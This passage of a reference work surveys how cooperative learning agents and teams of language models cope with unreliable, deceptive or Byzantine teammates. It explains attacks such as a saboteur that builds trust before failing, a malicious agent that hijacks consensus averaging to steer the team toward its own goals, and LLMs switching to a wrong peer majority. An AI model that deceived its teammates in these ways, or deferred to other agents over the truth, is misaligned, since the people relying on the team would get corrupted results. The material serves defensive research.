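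In their experiment, an agent with b = 1 learned to cooperate steadily, while a standard learner (PPO) hunted stag about 63% of the time. With extra noise in the partner's behaviour, the b = 1 agent hunted stag more than 92% of the time and PPO about 75%. An agent with b = −1, which learned more from an unpredictable partner, nearly always hunted hares.

The partner in this test was a program that drew a new random strategy at every step, not another learner. If the draw favoured neither action, the partner hunted stag only about half the time. An agent that kept cooperating would then average 2 points in the example game instead of a possible 3, although its partner would benefit. Steady cooperation is therefore a doubtful measure of success with such a partner.

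### Does caution help or hurt cooperation?

A more familiar way to handle an uncertain partner is to make the agent risk-averse, so that it accepts a lower average reward to avoid bad outcomes. Ganguly and colleagues argue that this makes cooperation harder to sustain, because hunting stag is the risky choice.

Their argument subtracts a multiple k of the standard deviation from the average reward. With Δ = r_c − r_s, cooperating with a partner whose cooperation rate is q is then worth

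r_s + qΔ − kΔ√(q(1 − q)).

The new threshold is the value of q at which this equals the safe reward, r_h. Subtracting r_s from both sides and dividing by Δ gives

q − k√(q(1 − q)) = p*.

For payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 and k = 0.5, the cautious hunter needs a partner that cooperates 90% of the time, rather than 75%. At 90%, the average reward is 3.6 and the standard deviation is 1.2, so subtracting half the standard deviation leaves 3.

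The paper instead gives the threshold as p* + k√(p*(1 − p*))/Δ, which is 0.80 here. The final division by Δ is a mistake, because Δ has already cancelled in the substitution. Multiplying every payoff by ten cannot change the hunter's decision, since the average and the standard deviation both grow tenfold, yet it lowers the printed threshold from 0.80 to 0.76. The mistake does not undermine the argument. In this example, caution raises the threshold about three times as much as the printed formula implies.

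Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, reach a more favourable view of risk aversion. Their agents allow for a partner that departs from its expected behaviour, and treat large departures as less plausible than small ones. One of their measures values an uncertain reward u at

−(1/t) log E[exp(−t u)],

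where a larger t means more caution. As t approaches zero this becomes the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the worst case.

One study tested agents with different levels of risk aversion in the soup-making game Overcooked, using a cramped kitchen. The cooks trained together. In the test, one of them followed its usual policy but was sometimes forced to take a fixed action, such as always moving in the same direction. When this happened at 30% of the steps, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their normal reward, while agents with little or no risk aversion kept less than 40%. All these teams earned similar rewards with their usual partners, so caution had not reduced normal performance much.

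Gonzales and colleagues also paired cooks that had not trained together. Moderately cautious cooks earned two to three times as much reward as partners trained with a method based on Nash equilibrium (mutual best responses). This is weaker evidence of good teamwork because the game also rewards intermediate steps such as loading the pot. A cook that earns more than its partner may be doing more of the work, and the comparison does not show that the pair delivered more soup than another pair would have.

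The two papers agree about the Stag Hunt. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 and t = 0.5, the measure used by Gonzales and colleagues also raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.90. In their version, where hunters move around a grid and a hare is worth 2, the most cautious agents settled on hares and earned a team return of about 20, while the least cautious hunted stags and earned about 60. The cautious agents lost almost nothing when a partner misbehaved, but only because they no longer depended on it. The stag hunters would have had to lose about two-thirds of their reward before they did worse than the cautious agents.

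A cautious hunter can reduce its risk only by giving up on the stag, but a cautious cook can still work with its partner in looser ways. In the next example, a cook can hand ingredients directly to its partner, leave them on a counter or make soup alone. The cautious score is the average minus one standard deviation.

| Way of working | Reward if the partner does its part | Reward if it does not | Average with a 90% reliable partner | Cautious score | Average if reliability falls to 60% |
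|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct handover | 10 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Counter | 8 | 5 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Alone | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A cook that maximizes only its average score chooses the direct handover. A cautious cook uses the counter, which scores 1.3 points less than the direct handover while the partner is reliable and 0.8 points more if the partner becomes unreliable. Without the counter, the cautious cook would work alone, as the hunter does.

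The papers also study disturbances at different stages. Ganguly and colleagues consider noise during training, when one agent's withdrawal teaches the other to withdraw. In Overcooked, the disturbance came after the agents had learned to cooperate and their policies had stopped changing, so caution could make them less fragile without setting off a spiral of distrust.

The evidence on noise during training is harder to interpret because Ganguly and colleagues use their labels inconsistently. In the main experiment, they call b = 1 risk-seeking, and agents with this setting cooperate best. In an appendix, they call b = 1 risk-averse, and these agents' cooperation drops to about 50% with 40% noise in the partner's behaviour, while risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents stay above 90%. The labels may refer to caution about rewards in the appendix and to damped learning in the main experiment,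 but Ganguly and colleagues do not make this clear. Their Stag Hunt calculation supports their argument better than these results do.

### Exploration, incompetence and deceit

A partner may fail to cooperate because it is trying something new, is bad at the task or wants to do harm. If an explorer, a bungler and a saboteur each fail 30% of the time, each has a 27% chance of failing exactly 3 times in 10 rounds, so a count of 3 failures doesn't help an agent tell which one its partner is.

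The timing of failures can be more informative than their frequency. An explorer should fail less often as it learns. A bungler fails regardless of the stakes, but a saboteur can fail only when the stakes are high. If 90 of 100 rounds are worth 1 point each and the other 10 are worth 20 each, a bungler that fails in a tenth of each kind loses the team 29 points. A saboteur that fails only in the 10 important rounds loses it 200. Both have a cooperation rate of 90%, so they get the same trust factor.

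If the first three failures all came in important rounds, the chance of a bungler doing this by accident would be only 1 in 1,000. An agent that tracked the stakes would have good reason to be suspicious, but the team would already have lost 60 points.

A saboteur can also earn trust before doing harm. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, two failures to fire raised the soldier's suspicion above 50%. If the teammate first fires as agreed five times, suspicion falls from 10% to about 0.01%, and it then takes seven failures, five more than before, to raise it above 50%.

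This happens because the soldier assumes that a compromised teammate misbehaves at a constant rate. If it allowed for one that acts exactly like a healthy teammate for the first five moves, it would learn nothing from those moves. Its suspicion would stay at 10%, and two failures would again be enough. However, honest teammates could no longer earn any trust during those moves.

Li and colleagues trained their attackers against the frozen team and its beliefs, so the attackers had a chance to learn this kind of deception. The teams still did well, which suggests that the belief network was not easy to fool within a single game. An attacker that cooperates for many games before doing harm would be a different test, because the method redraws the types for each game.

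*Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) raises the same worry about agents that can reward one another for good behaviour. Such rewards can help a group cooperate, but they also let an agent with different goals shape what the others learn. Most research on these methods assumed the agents were much alike, so it left open whether a competitor inside the group could win the others' trust.

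Even a perfect record and complete knowledge of who is compromised may not be enough. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team whose central planner assigns every agent an action. Compromised agents can see the plan and secretly do something else. The planner sees only its own plan, the reward and what happens next.

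Here is a simple case of the kind their proof relies on. Every day the planner sends two robots along route A or route B, and it knows that the second robot is compromised. That robot can ruin the delivery on only one of the routes. So far it has behaved well, and every delivery on both routes has earned 1 point, so the planner cannot tell from past deliveries which route is safe.

The planner may risk losing a full point every day if it always chooses A, and it risks losing half a point on average if it chooses at random. Experience doesn't help while the robot keeps behaving well. Sun and Wang prove that, for any learning method, there are cases where the gap between its guaranteed reward and the best possible guarantee adds up to at least K/2 over K rounds. The team may lose no actual reward during those rounds.

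An attacker that always uses its most damaging attack is easier to learn about, because every attack shows what it can do. For that case, Sun and Wang give a method whose total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of games, so the average shortfall per game roughly halves when the number of games quadruples. If the attacker holds back, the bound increases by the difference between what the team earned and what it would have earned under the worst attack.

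Sun and Wang's method learns which plans still give good results when someone interferes. It does this without identifying which agents are compromised, so it doesn't have to distinguish an incompetent agent from a malicious one. The result is theoretical and assumes a planning step for which Sun and Wang do not establish a fast algorithm.

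## What happens when agents average their estimates with a bad neighbour?

The team Sun and Wang study has a central planner. Agents without one, such as sensors in a network or vehicles with different owners, can learn together by averaging their estimates with their neighbours'. The agents then affect each other's learning as well as each other's actions, and a single agent that does not average can draw all the others towards its own estimate. Discarding extreme estimates limits the harm but also loses some information from honest agents.

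### Learning by averaging

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, considered agents that all see the state of the environment and one another's actions, but only their own rewards. The agents aim to maximise the team's average reward, which none of them can observe. Suppose a joint plan earns three robots 12, 3 and 0 points. The average is 5, but if each robot judged the plan by its own reward, the first would rate it at 12 and the third at 0.

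Each agent i has its own critic, with parameters ω_i. After every step it calculates the critic's error,

δ_i = r_i − μ_i + Q(s′, a′; ω_i) − Q(s, a; ω_i),

where μ_i is a running average of its own reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and actions. It adjusts its parameters to reduce the error and sends the adjusted version, ω̃_i, to its neighbours. It then replaces its own parameters with a weighted average of those it holds and those it has received:

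ω_i ← Σ_j c_ij ω̃_j.

The weights c_ij add up to 1. Repeated averaging spreads information about every agent's rewards through the network without any agent revealing its rewards directly. Each agent uses its critic to improve its own policy. Zhang and colleagues proved that the procedure converges when the critics are linear, meaning that each value estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features of the situation. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) averages critics in the same way.

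Averaging lets every member of a team influence all the others. Zhang and colleagues still listed robustness against malicious attacks as an advantage of their approach, because a team without a central controller has no single point to attack.

### A neighbour that always reports 0

In this calculation, devised for this reference, four agents estimate the value of a plan. Three are honest and start at 10, and the fourth always reports 0. In each round, an honest agent gives weight w to the average of the other three reports and 1 − w to its own current value, x:

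x ← (1 − w)x + w(x + x + 0)/3 = (1 − w/3)x.

The honest value shrinks by the same factor every round until nothing is left. The weight w affects only how long this takes.

Now suppose each honest agent gives the weight 1 − w to its original evidence of 10 instead of to its current value. The value then settles where x = 10(1 − w) + 2wx/3, which gives

x = 10(1 − w) / (1 − 2w/3).

| Weight w on the others | Current value kept: after 10 rounds | Current value kept: in the end | Original evidence kept: in the end |
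|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 9.6 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0 | 8.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.5 |

With evidence to hold on to, the strength of the coupling determines the final damage and not only its speed.

Agents' estimates can move closer together while becoming less accurate. If the three honest agents have evidence of 8, 10 and 12 and give their neighbours' estimates a weight of w = 0.3, their own estimates settle between about 7.5 and 10.0. At w = 0.9, they settle between about 2.3 and 2.7, much further from the truth.

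Agents that learn by Zhang and colleagues' method do keep receiving evidence, in the form of rewards. But the convergence proof requires a learning rate that shrinks towards zero, while the averaging weights do not shrink. Suppose that before each round of averaging, an honest agent moves its value a fraction α of the way back to 10. At w = 0.3, the value settles at about 4.7 if α is 0.1, 0.8 if α is 0.01 and 0.09 if α is 0.001. As the learning rate falls towards zero, the rewards have less influence, and the honest agents' values approach the fourth agent's at any w above zero.

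### One agent that refuses to average

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Their malicious agent follows the normal procedure except that it never averages its neighbours' parameters into its own critic. It trains that critic only on its own rewards and sends the parameters to its neighbours, which average them in as usual. All the other critics then converge to the malicious agent's critic, and the team's policies converge to a point that locally maximises the malicious agent's objective, apart from errors in the critics' approximations. The malicious agent can also make up the rewards it learns from, so it can steer the team towards a goal of its choice.

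The proof covers one malicious agent, linear critics and a network that is connected on average. Adding honest agents may slow the takeover but does not prevent it.

Figura and colleagues tested the attack with neural networks on five agents in a six-by-six grid. Each agent had its own target cell and lost reward for its distance from the target and for collisions. Every honest agent averaged the five estimates with equal weight. After 200 training games without an attack, all five agents reached their targets. When one agent was malicious, it was the only one to reach its target. Its reward depended only on its own distance and collisions, so the critic it imposed on the others did not encourage them to approach their own targets.

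An agent could cause the same problem without bad intent. If its receiver breaks but its transmitter still works, it keeps sending its own estimates but never receives anyone else's. The rest of the team then gradually learns to maximize that agent's rewards, even if the agent reports them honestly.

### Discarding extreme values

A common defence is trimming, the kind of fixed rule that Fung and colleagues replaced with learned trust scores. Each agent discards the H largest and H smallest values it receives from its neighbours and averages the rest with its own, where H is the number of bad neighbours it must tolerate. In the example with H = 1, an honest agent receives 10, 10 and 0. It discards the 0 and one of the 10s, and stays at 10. It would stay at 10 whatever number the bad agent reported.

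The rule can fail if the network has too few links between its parts, even when every agent is honest. Suppose there are two groups of five, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one agent in the other. Everyone in the first group starts with an estimate of 10, and everyone in the second starts with 0. Each agent in the first group receives four 10s and one 0, discards the 0 as extreme and stays at 10. The second group stays at 0 for the same reason, so the two groups never agree.

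The guarantees for trimming require the network to be robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. Trimming needs r = 2H + 1. An agent with that many outside neighbours discards 2H values, so it always keeps at least one value from outside its group.

Trimming is guaranteed to tolerate one bad neighbour if the network is 3-robust. A fully connected team of five meets this condition, but a team of four does not, because if it splits into two pairs, each agent has only two neighbours outside its pair. The condition is not necessary, since trimming still works in the four-agent example.

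Real critics have many parameters, and trimming each one separately can still let a bad agent distort the estimate. Suppose a critic's estimate in some situation is the sum of two parameters. Three honest agents hold (1, 9), (5, 5) and (9, 1), so all three estimate the value at 10. A bad agent sends (9, 9). The agent at (5, 5) receives 1, 9 and 9 for the first parameter and keeps 9, then receives 9, 1 and 9 for the second and keeps 9 again. The two parameters it keeps give an estimate of 18, even though each is within the range of the honest agents' values.

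Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) address this in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* by projecting the parameters onto the features of the current situation before trimming. Each neighbour's message becomes a single number, so a bad agent has to get one false number past the filter instead of many small distortions. In the example, the agent would compare estimates of 10, 10 and 18, and keep 10.

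The guarantee allows each honest agent up to H bad neighbours, which can send anything and take any action, if the network is (2H + 1)-robust. With linear critics, the honest agents' estimates then reach a bounded common value, and their policies converge to a region around a local optimum for the honest team. The result for policies also requires the bad agents' own policies to settle eventually. Trimming protects only what the honest agents learn, and the optimum takes the bad agents' actions as given, so a robot that blocks a doorway still blocks it.

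### The price in honest information

Trimming did no harm in the first example because all the honest agents held the same value. Suppose they hold 8, 10 and 12 instead, so the correct average is 10. The fourth agent reports 0, and each honest agent takes the simple average of its own value and the one value it keeps after trimming.

| Honest agent | Receives | Keeps | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
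| Holds 8 | 10, 12, 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Holds 10 | 8, 12, 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Holds 12 | 8, 10, 0 | 8 | 10 |

All three agents drop the 12 and, after further rounds, settle at 9, the average of 8 and 10. If the bad agent always reports 20 instead, they drop the 8 and settle at 11, the average of 10 and 12. The bad agent can no longer move the team to any value it likes, but it can choose which agent's evidence the team loses.

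A better rule could not fully solve the problem. If the fourth agent is honest and its evidence really is 0, the correct average is 7.5. A liar can send exactly the same messages, so the others would have to use the same information to reach 10 when the agent is lying and 7.5 when it is honest.

*On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if agents have different rewards and up to f of them may send false messages, no algorithm can guarantee that the honest agents learn the exact average of their rewards. This is true even if every agent can communicate with every other and the bad agents otherwise behave normally.

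Hairi and colleagues then considered a weaker goal, a weighted average in which some honest agents may count for more than others. No algorithm can guarantee that more than |N| − f of the honest agents get nonzero weight, where |N| is the number of honest agents. In the trimming example this limit is 3 − 1 = 2, and two honest agents did get nonzero weight. They assume a team of at least 3f + 1 agents, the same minimum as in the Byzantine Generals Problem. The next table applies the limit to teams of that minimum size.

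| Team size | Bad agents (f) | Honest agents | Most honest agents sure to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 34 |

In large teams of this kind, the guarantee covers little more than half of the honest agents. It covers a larger share when bad agents are rarer. With one bad agent in a team of 100, it can cover up to 98 of the 99 honest agents.

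A team that allows for liars can lose the input of honest agents even when it has no liars. If ten honest agents allow for three liars, no algorithm can guarantee that more than seven of the ten will influence the result. This matters most when an agent has unusual but important information, such as a reading from the only sensor near a leak.

### What "fully resilient" means in the 2026 papers

Two papers from 2026 guarantee exact results instead of approximate ones. They assume that every agent is honest and that attackers can interfere only with the links between agents. These assumptions avoid the limit that Hairi and colleagues proved, but they mean the guarantees don't apply to a team with a bad agent.

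*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, April 2026) presents a method that checks messages by comparing copies. Each agent sends its estimate to its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs. An agent therefore receives a copy of another agent's estimate through each neighbour they share, and one directly if they are neighbours themselves. It accepts the estimate only after receiving enough identical copies.

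The attacker can alter or block messages in both directions on up to F links in each of the two rounds. With F = 1, a first-round attack can give a false estimate to two agents, both of which may pass it on as genuine. A second-round attack can add one more false copy. An agent may therefore receive three false copies, so it waits for four that match, or 3F + 1 in general.

The network must also be (6F + 1, 0)-redundant. For F = 1, this means any two agents have either no routes between them or at least seven, counting only direct links and routes through one shared neighbour. The pairs that have routes must also connect the whole network. Attacks can spoil at most three of the seven copies, which leaves the four that an agent needs.

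"Fully" here means that every agent's estimates converge, with probability 1, to the values of the best possible policy. The method uses tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for every combination of state and action. The guarantee requires that there be finitely many combinations and that the team try each one infinitely often.

Lee and Panagou tested the method on ten robots that had to assign a pair of robots to each of six tasks at the lowest cost. In each round, an attacker replaced the messages on one link with an extreme value of 10,000. The new method found the best pair for all six tasks. A trimming method chose the wrong pair for four of them, although the network met its robustness condition.

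Trimming can introduce errors even when it removes every false message. In the earlier example, the agent that held 12 kept learning from the others, but they always discarded its value. This one-way flow gives some agents more influence than others. In the redundancy method, two agents either both accept each other's estimates or both reject them, so the flow of information stays balanced.

In September, *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) extended the idea to actor-critic learning, the kind Zhang and colleagues use. The network must be (r, r − 2F − 1)-redundant with r greater than 2F, and an agent accepts an estimate after receiving r − F identical copies. With F = 1 and r = 3, any two agents must have either no routes between them or at least three, and an agent needs two identical copies to accept an estimate.

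The smaller number of routes comes partly from assuming a weaker attacker, as well as from a better method. In the September paper, F limits the total number of corrupted transmissions across both rounds, and each affects one direction, so with F = 1 the attacker can corrupt one transmission per step. In the April paper, it could corrupt up to four, because it could attack one link in each of the two rounds, in both directions.

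"Fully" also has a weaker meaning in September. The critics converge to the values they would have reached without an attack, and the policies converge to a stable point of the attack-free learning process, which need not be the best policy. The proof requires linear critics and a linear estimate of the team's reward.

| | Trimming with projection (Figura, Lin and colleagues) | April 2026 | September 2026 |
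|---|---|---|---|
| Bad agents allowed | Up to H among each honest agent's neighbours | None | None |
| Attacks on links | Only as lies by bad agents | Up to F links in each of two rounds | Up to F transmissions per step |
| Network | (2H + 1)-robust | (6F + 1, 0)-redundant | (r, r − 2F − 1)-redundant, r > 2F |
| Learning method | Actor-critic, linear critics | Tabular Q-learning | Actor-critic, linear critics |
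| Result | Near a local optimum | Optimal values | Same limits as without an attack |

Redundancy is easier to check than robustness. The time needed to check redundancy grows with the cube of the number of agents, while no known method checks robustness efficiently in large networks. But redundancy can require many links. Lee and Panagou build suitable networks from a core of r agents connected to everyone. For ten agents and F = 1, their construction uses 42 of the 45 possible links under the April condition and 24 under the September one.

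The September test used neural networks, which the proof does not cover. Ten agents had to form a circle around a landmark while an attacker altered messages on one or two links. Over five training runs under attack, the new method earned about as much reward as ordinary averaging did without an attack. Ordinary averaging, trimming and the projection method all settled at lower rewards when attacked. Lee and Panagou designed their method for this kind of attack, which they acknowledge is weaker than an attack by the agents themselves.

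The redundancy check does not protect against the bad neighbour in the four-agent example. In a fully connected team of four, any two agents have three routes between them, so the network meets the September condition for F = 1. The bad neighbour sends 0 to everyone, and the honest agents pass it on unchanged. Each honest agent receives three identical copies, when it needs only two, and accepts the 0 as genuine. With the equal weights that the September method would use, the honest agents' value falls from 10 to about 0.6 in ten rounds.

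## Do teams of language models rely too much on unreliable colleagues?

Some teams are made up of language models, for example one that plans a program, another that writes it and a third that tests it. Most of these models work together because they are prompted to, and were not trained with a coordination bonus. Experiments on them can therefore test whether agents rely too much on a bad colleague, but not whether a bonus would make them do so. In the most detailed recent test, nearly all the models coped when a colleague failed to reply, but many accepted a colleague's plausible answer to the wrong question.

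### An answer to the wrong question

*Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) introduced the Unreliable Colleagues Benchmark, a set of 1,000 task groups in which a main agent gathers facts from its colleagues. Each task has three candidates, five to seven conditions that a candidate must meet, and a calculation for the one who meets them all. Five to seven colleagues, all played by another language model, hold the facts in private records. The main agent can question several of them in one round, or wait. Its answer counts as correct only if both the choice of candidate and the calculated number are right.

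In one task, a committee needs a mine director. Marcus Vance is the only candidate who qualifies. He has 17 years of underground experience, more than the 12 required, and he passed a background check in March 2026, as required. His relocation grant is 45,000 Australian dollars and his allowance is 15,000, so the correct answer is to appoint him with a package of 60,000.

Every task has a version in which all the colleagues answer properly and three in which one necessary colleague does not:

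- **Wrong context:** the colleague reports that Vance failed the April check, which is true but irrelevant.
- **Incomplete:** the colleague says that he has between 5 and 30 years of experience.
- **Missed:** the colleague does not respond to the first request.

The colleague never lies, and the main agent can still get the right fact by asking for it again. The table shows the accuracy of nine of the thirteen models tested.

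| Main agent | All colleagues reliable | Wrong context | Incomplete | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Hy4 | 98.8% | 91.2% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| Qwen4-Max | 98.2% | 85.1% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 74.1% | 88.5% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 77.0% | 97.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 99.1% | 45.5% | 90.5% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 14.5% | 73.8% | 89.3% |
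| Gemma 4 31B | 90.4% | 11.6% | 64.6% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4% | 9.0% | 24.0% | 31.1% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did almost equally well with reliable colleagues. When one colleague answered for the wrong context, accuracy fell by 52.9 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.0 for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol sent a corrective follow-up in only 46.6% of these runs, compared with 90.8% for Claude Opus 5. Each model's accuracy is within a point of its follow-up rate, which suggests that most failures occurred because the model didn't ask again. The two don't always match in individual runs, however, and Claude Opus 5 recovered the fact and then answered correctly in only 78.5% of its runs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash sent no corrective follow-up in 86.7% of its runs.

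The models handled silence much better. Every model except Muse-Glimmer-30B lost at most 3.3 points when a colleague missed the request. But they often recovered inefficiently. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, needed an average of 2.8 extra rounds and spent about half of them waiting.

### Asking again instead of ignoring

An agent that learned to ignore the unreliable colleague would fail these tasks too. For each necessary colleague, a program confirmed that the answer is uncertain without that colleague's facts. If the main agent gave the colleague with the background checks a trust weight of zero, it could not know whether Vance passed in March.

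Discounting a teammate works when others have much the same information. Trimming, for example, can drop one neighbour's estimate because the remaining estimates describe the same quantity. In the benchmark, no other agent has the missing fact, so the main agent has to compare the reply with its request, notice that the reply is about the wrong month, and ask about March.

Suppose that 10% of replies have the wrong context, that asking again always produces the right fact, and that each extra question costs as much as 0.02 of a correct answer. If the other facts leave two equally likely answers, the main agent's options compare as follows:

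| Response to the colleague | Average score |
|---|---|
| Accept every reply | 0.90 |
| Ignore every reply and guess | 0.50 |
| Ask again after every reply | 0.98 |
| Ask again only when the reply does not match the request | 0.998 |

Asking again works because the colleague corrects its mistakes when questioned. A deceptive colleague could present the April result as the March one and repeat the claim when asked again. The main agent would then need a second source, which these tasks do not provide.

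### Warnings and hints

Warning agents that others might be unreliable made little difference. Huang and colleagues added the sentence "Some role agents may be unreliable" to the instructions of four models. With one unreliable colleague or none, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points. Gemma 4 31B, for example, improved from 11.6% to 13.8% with wrong-context replies. All four models were fairly weak at spotting such replies, so the result may not apply to models that are better at it.

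More specific hints helped much more. After the faulty reply, six models received one of four hints: that some reply needed attention, which reply it was, what was wrong with it, or what to do about it. With the most specific hint, four of the six came close to their normal accuracy on wrong-context tasks. Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3.5-9B stayed far below theirs, so they had trouble not only with noticing the fault but also with carrying out the correction or using the new fact.

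### Several unreliable colleagues

Huang and colleagues then gave five models up to three colleagues with the same fault.

| Main agent | Wrong context: one, two or three colleagues | Missed: one, two or three colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.1%, 29.1%, 24.3% | 96.2%, 86.6%, 70.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.6%, 3.5%, 0.2% | 87.5%, 79.4%, 47.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 16.9%, 6.0%, 3.3% | 55.1%, 50.0%, 49.6% |
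| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.7%, 3.8%, 1.8% | 76.1%, 76.8%, 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0%, 3.3%, 1.8% | 31.1%, 33.7%, 33.8% |

Wrong-context replies did more damage as they became more common, but the effects of missed requests and incomplete replies depended on the model. When the number of colleagues giving incomplete replies rose from one to three, Mistral Small 4 fell from 43.7% to 11.8%, while GLM-5.3-Flash rose slightly, from 87.8% to 89.6%.

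A harder test included one colleague with each of the three faults. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell to 19.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's to 45.2%. If the faults had affected accuracy independently, we would expect about 34% and 65%, the product of each model's accuracies on the separate faults. Keeping track of several problems at once therefore seems to add to the difficulty of the individual faults.

### One faulty agent in different team structures

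In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues studied how a team's structure affects the harm from one faulty member. They used six existing systems, built on the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, for programming, mathematics, translation and judging text. They either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors or inserted errors into its messages. The other agents did not know about the fault.

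| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | All exchange messages as equals | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent oversees others that exchange messages | 5.5% |

The researchers attribute the hierarchy's advantage to the higher-level agent, which can compare several versions of the answer. An agent in a chain sees only what the previous one passed on. The three structures ranked in the same order with both models and both kinds of fault. The exact figures are less certain, since the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams. Only two systems represented each structure, and the systems differed in their roles and instructions as well as their structure.

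Subtle errors did more harm than obvious ones, as they did in the Unreliable Colleagues Benchmark. Code that ran but did the wrong thing lowered performance more than code with broken syntax. In three of the six systems, raising the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60% improved the result, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. Agents could also accept a faulty program if it contained a comment that the bug was already fixed.

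Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. The Challenger is an instruction to every agent to question the work it receives, and the Inspector is an extra agent that checks and corrects messages. The table shows their effect on a three-agent programming chain.

| Coder | No checks | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Instructed to make errors | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
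| Errors inserted into its messages | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

With both remedies, the chain regained up to 96.4% of the accuracy it had lost, and checking did not lower its accuracy when the coder was healthy. These instructions may have worked better than the benchmark's general warning partly because an agent can check code against the task description by itself, whereas in the benchmark it has to recognise that a fact is missing and go back to the only colleague who has it.

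### Deferring to a majority

Following a majority is a different problem from trusting one bad source. An agent that gives in to a majority may already have worked out the right answer, whereas the main agent in the benchmark has no independent knowledge of Vance's background check.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested this on 3,299 multiple-choice questions. A model answered each question alone, and then again after six other agents had all given the same answer. In some tests the model had also seen the six agents answer earlier questions, but it was not told which of their answers were right. The table shows how often a model that answered correctly alone switched to a wrong answer in the group.

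| Model | Peers wrong, no track record | Peers right earlier, now wrong | Peers wrong earlier, now right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

The last column shows that distrust can lead to wrong answers. Even though the model could answer correctly by itself and its peers now agreed with that answer, it answered wrongly almost half the time on average. It seems to have judged the answer by who gave it. But the measure counts every change from right to wrong, so some changes may have had other causes, such as the longer conversation.

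The number of agreeing peers mattered more than the length of their track record. When that number fell from six to three, Llama 3 70B's rate in the last column dropped from 69.9% to 32.6%. Cutting the track record from five rounds to one lowered it only to a little over 62%. A single dissenter did not always help. With Qwen2 72B, it raised the error rate after earlier correct answers from about 30% to 39.9%.

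Weng and colleagues also asked the models to double-check their answers. This roughly halved Llama 3 70B's error rates in the last two columns, to 22.8% and 35.2%. But it raised Qwen2 72B's rate from 30.5% to 45.0% when previously reliable peers were wrong, because the model often gave up its own answer for the majority's. This kind of double-checking adds no new facts, whereas asking a colleague a follow-up question can. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

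### Scoring the answer, not the speaker

A team may also contain agents that lie about how reliable they are. An earlier defence, CP-WBFT, gives more influence to agents that report high confidence, so a liar can simply claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, proposed Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which each agent judges the answers for itself:

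1. It answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It exchanges answers with its neighbours and scores theirs.
3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards up to F of the lowest, where F is the number of bad neighbours it must tolerate.
4. It revises its own answer in light of the rest.

The agents repeat the exchange, scoring and revision several times. If F is 1 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, it discards only the answer scored 0.3. Unlike ordinary trimming, SAC keeps the highest values and is designed for an (F + 1)-robust network instead of a (2F + 1)-robust one.

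Lee and colleagues prove that a reliable agent never keeps an answer that it scores lower than every reliable agent's answer. This doesn't guarantee that the answers it keeps are correct. The researchers acknowledge that an overconfident agent can give a wrong answer a high score and discard the right ones.

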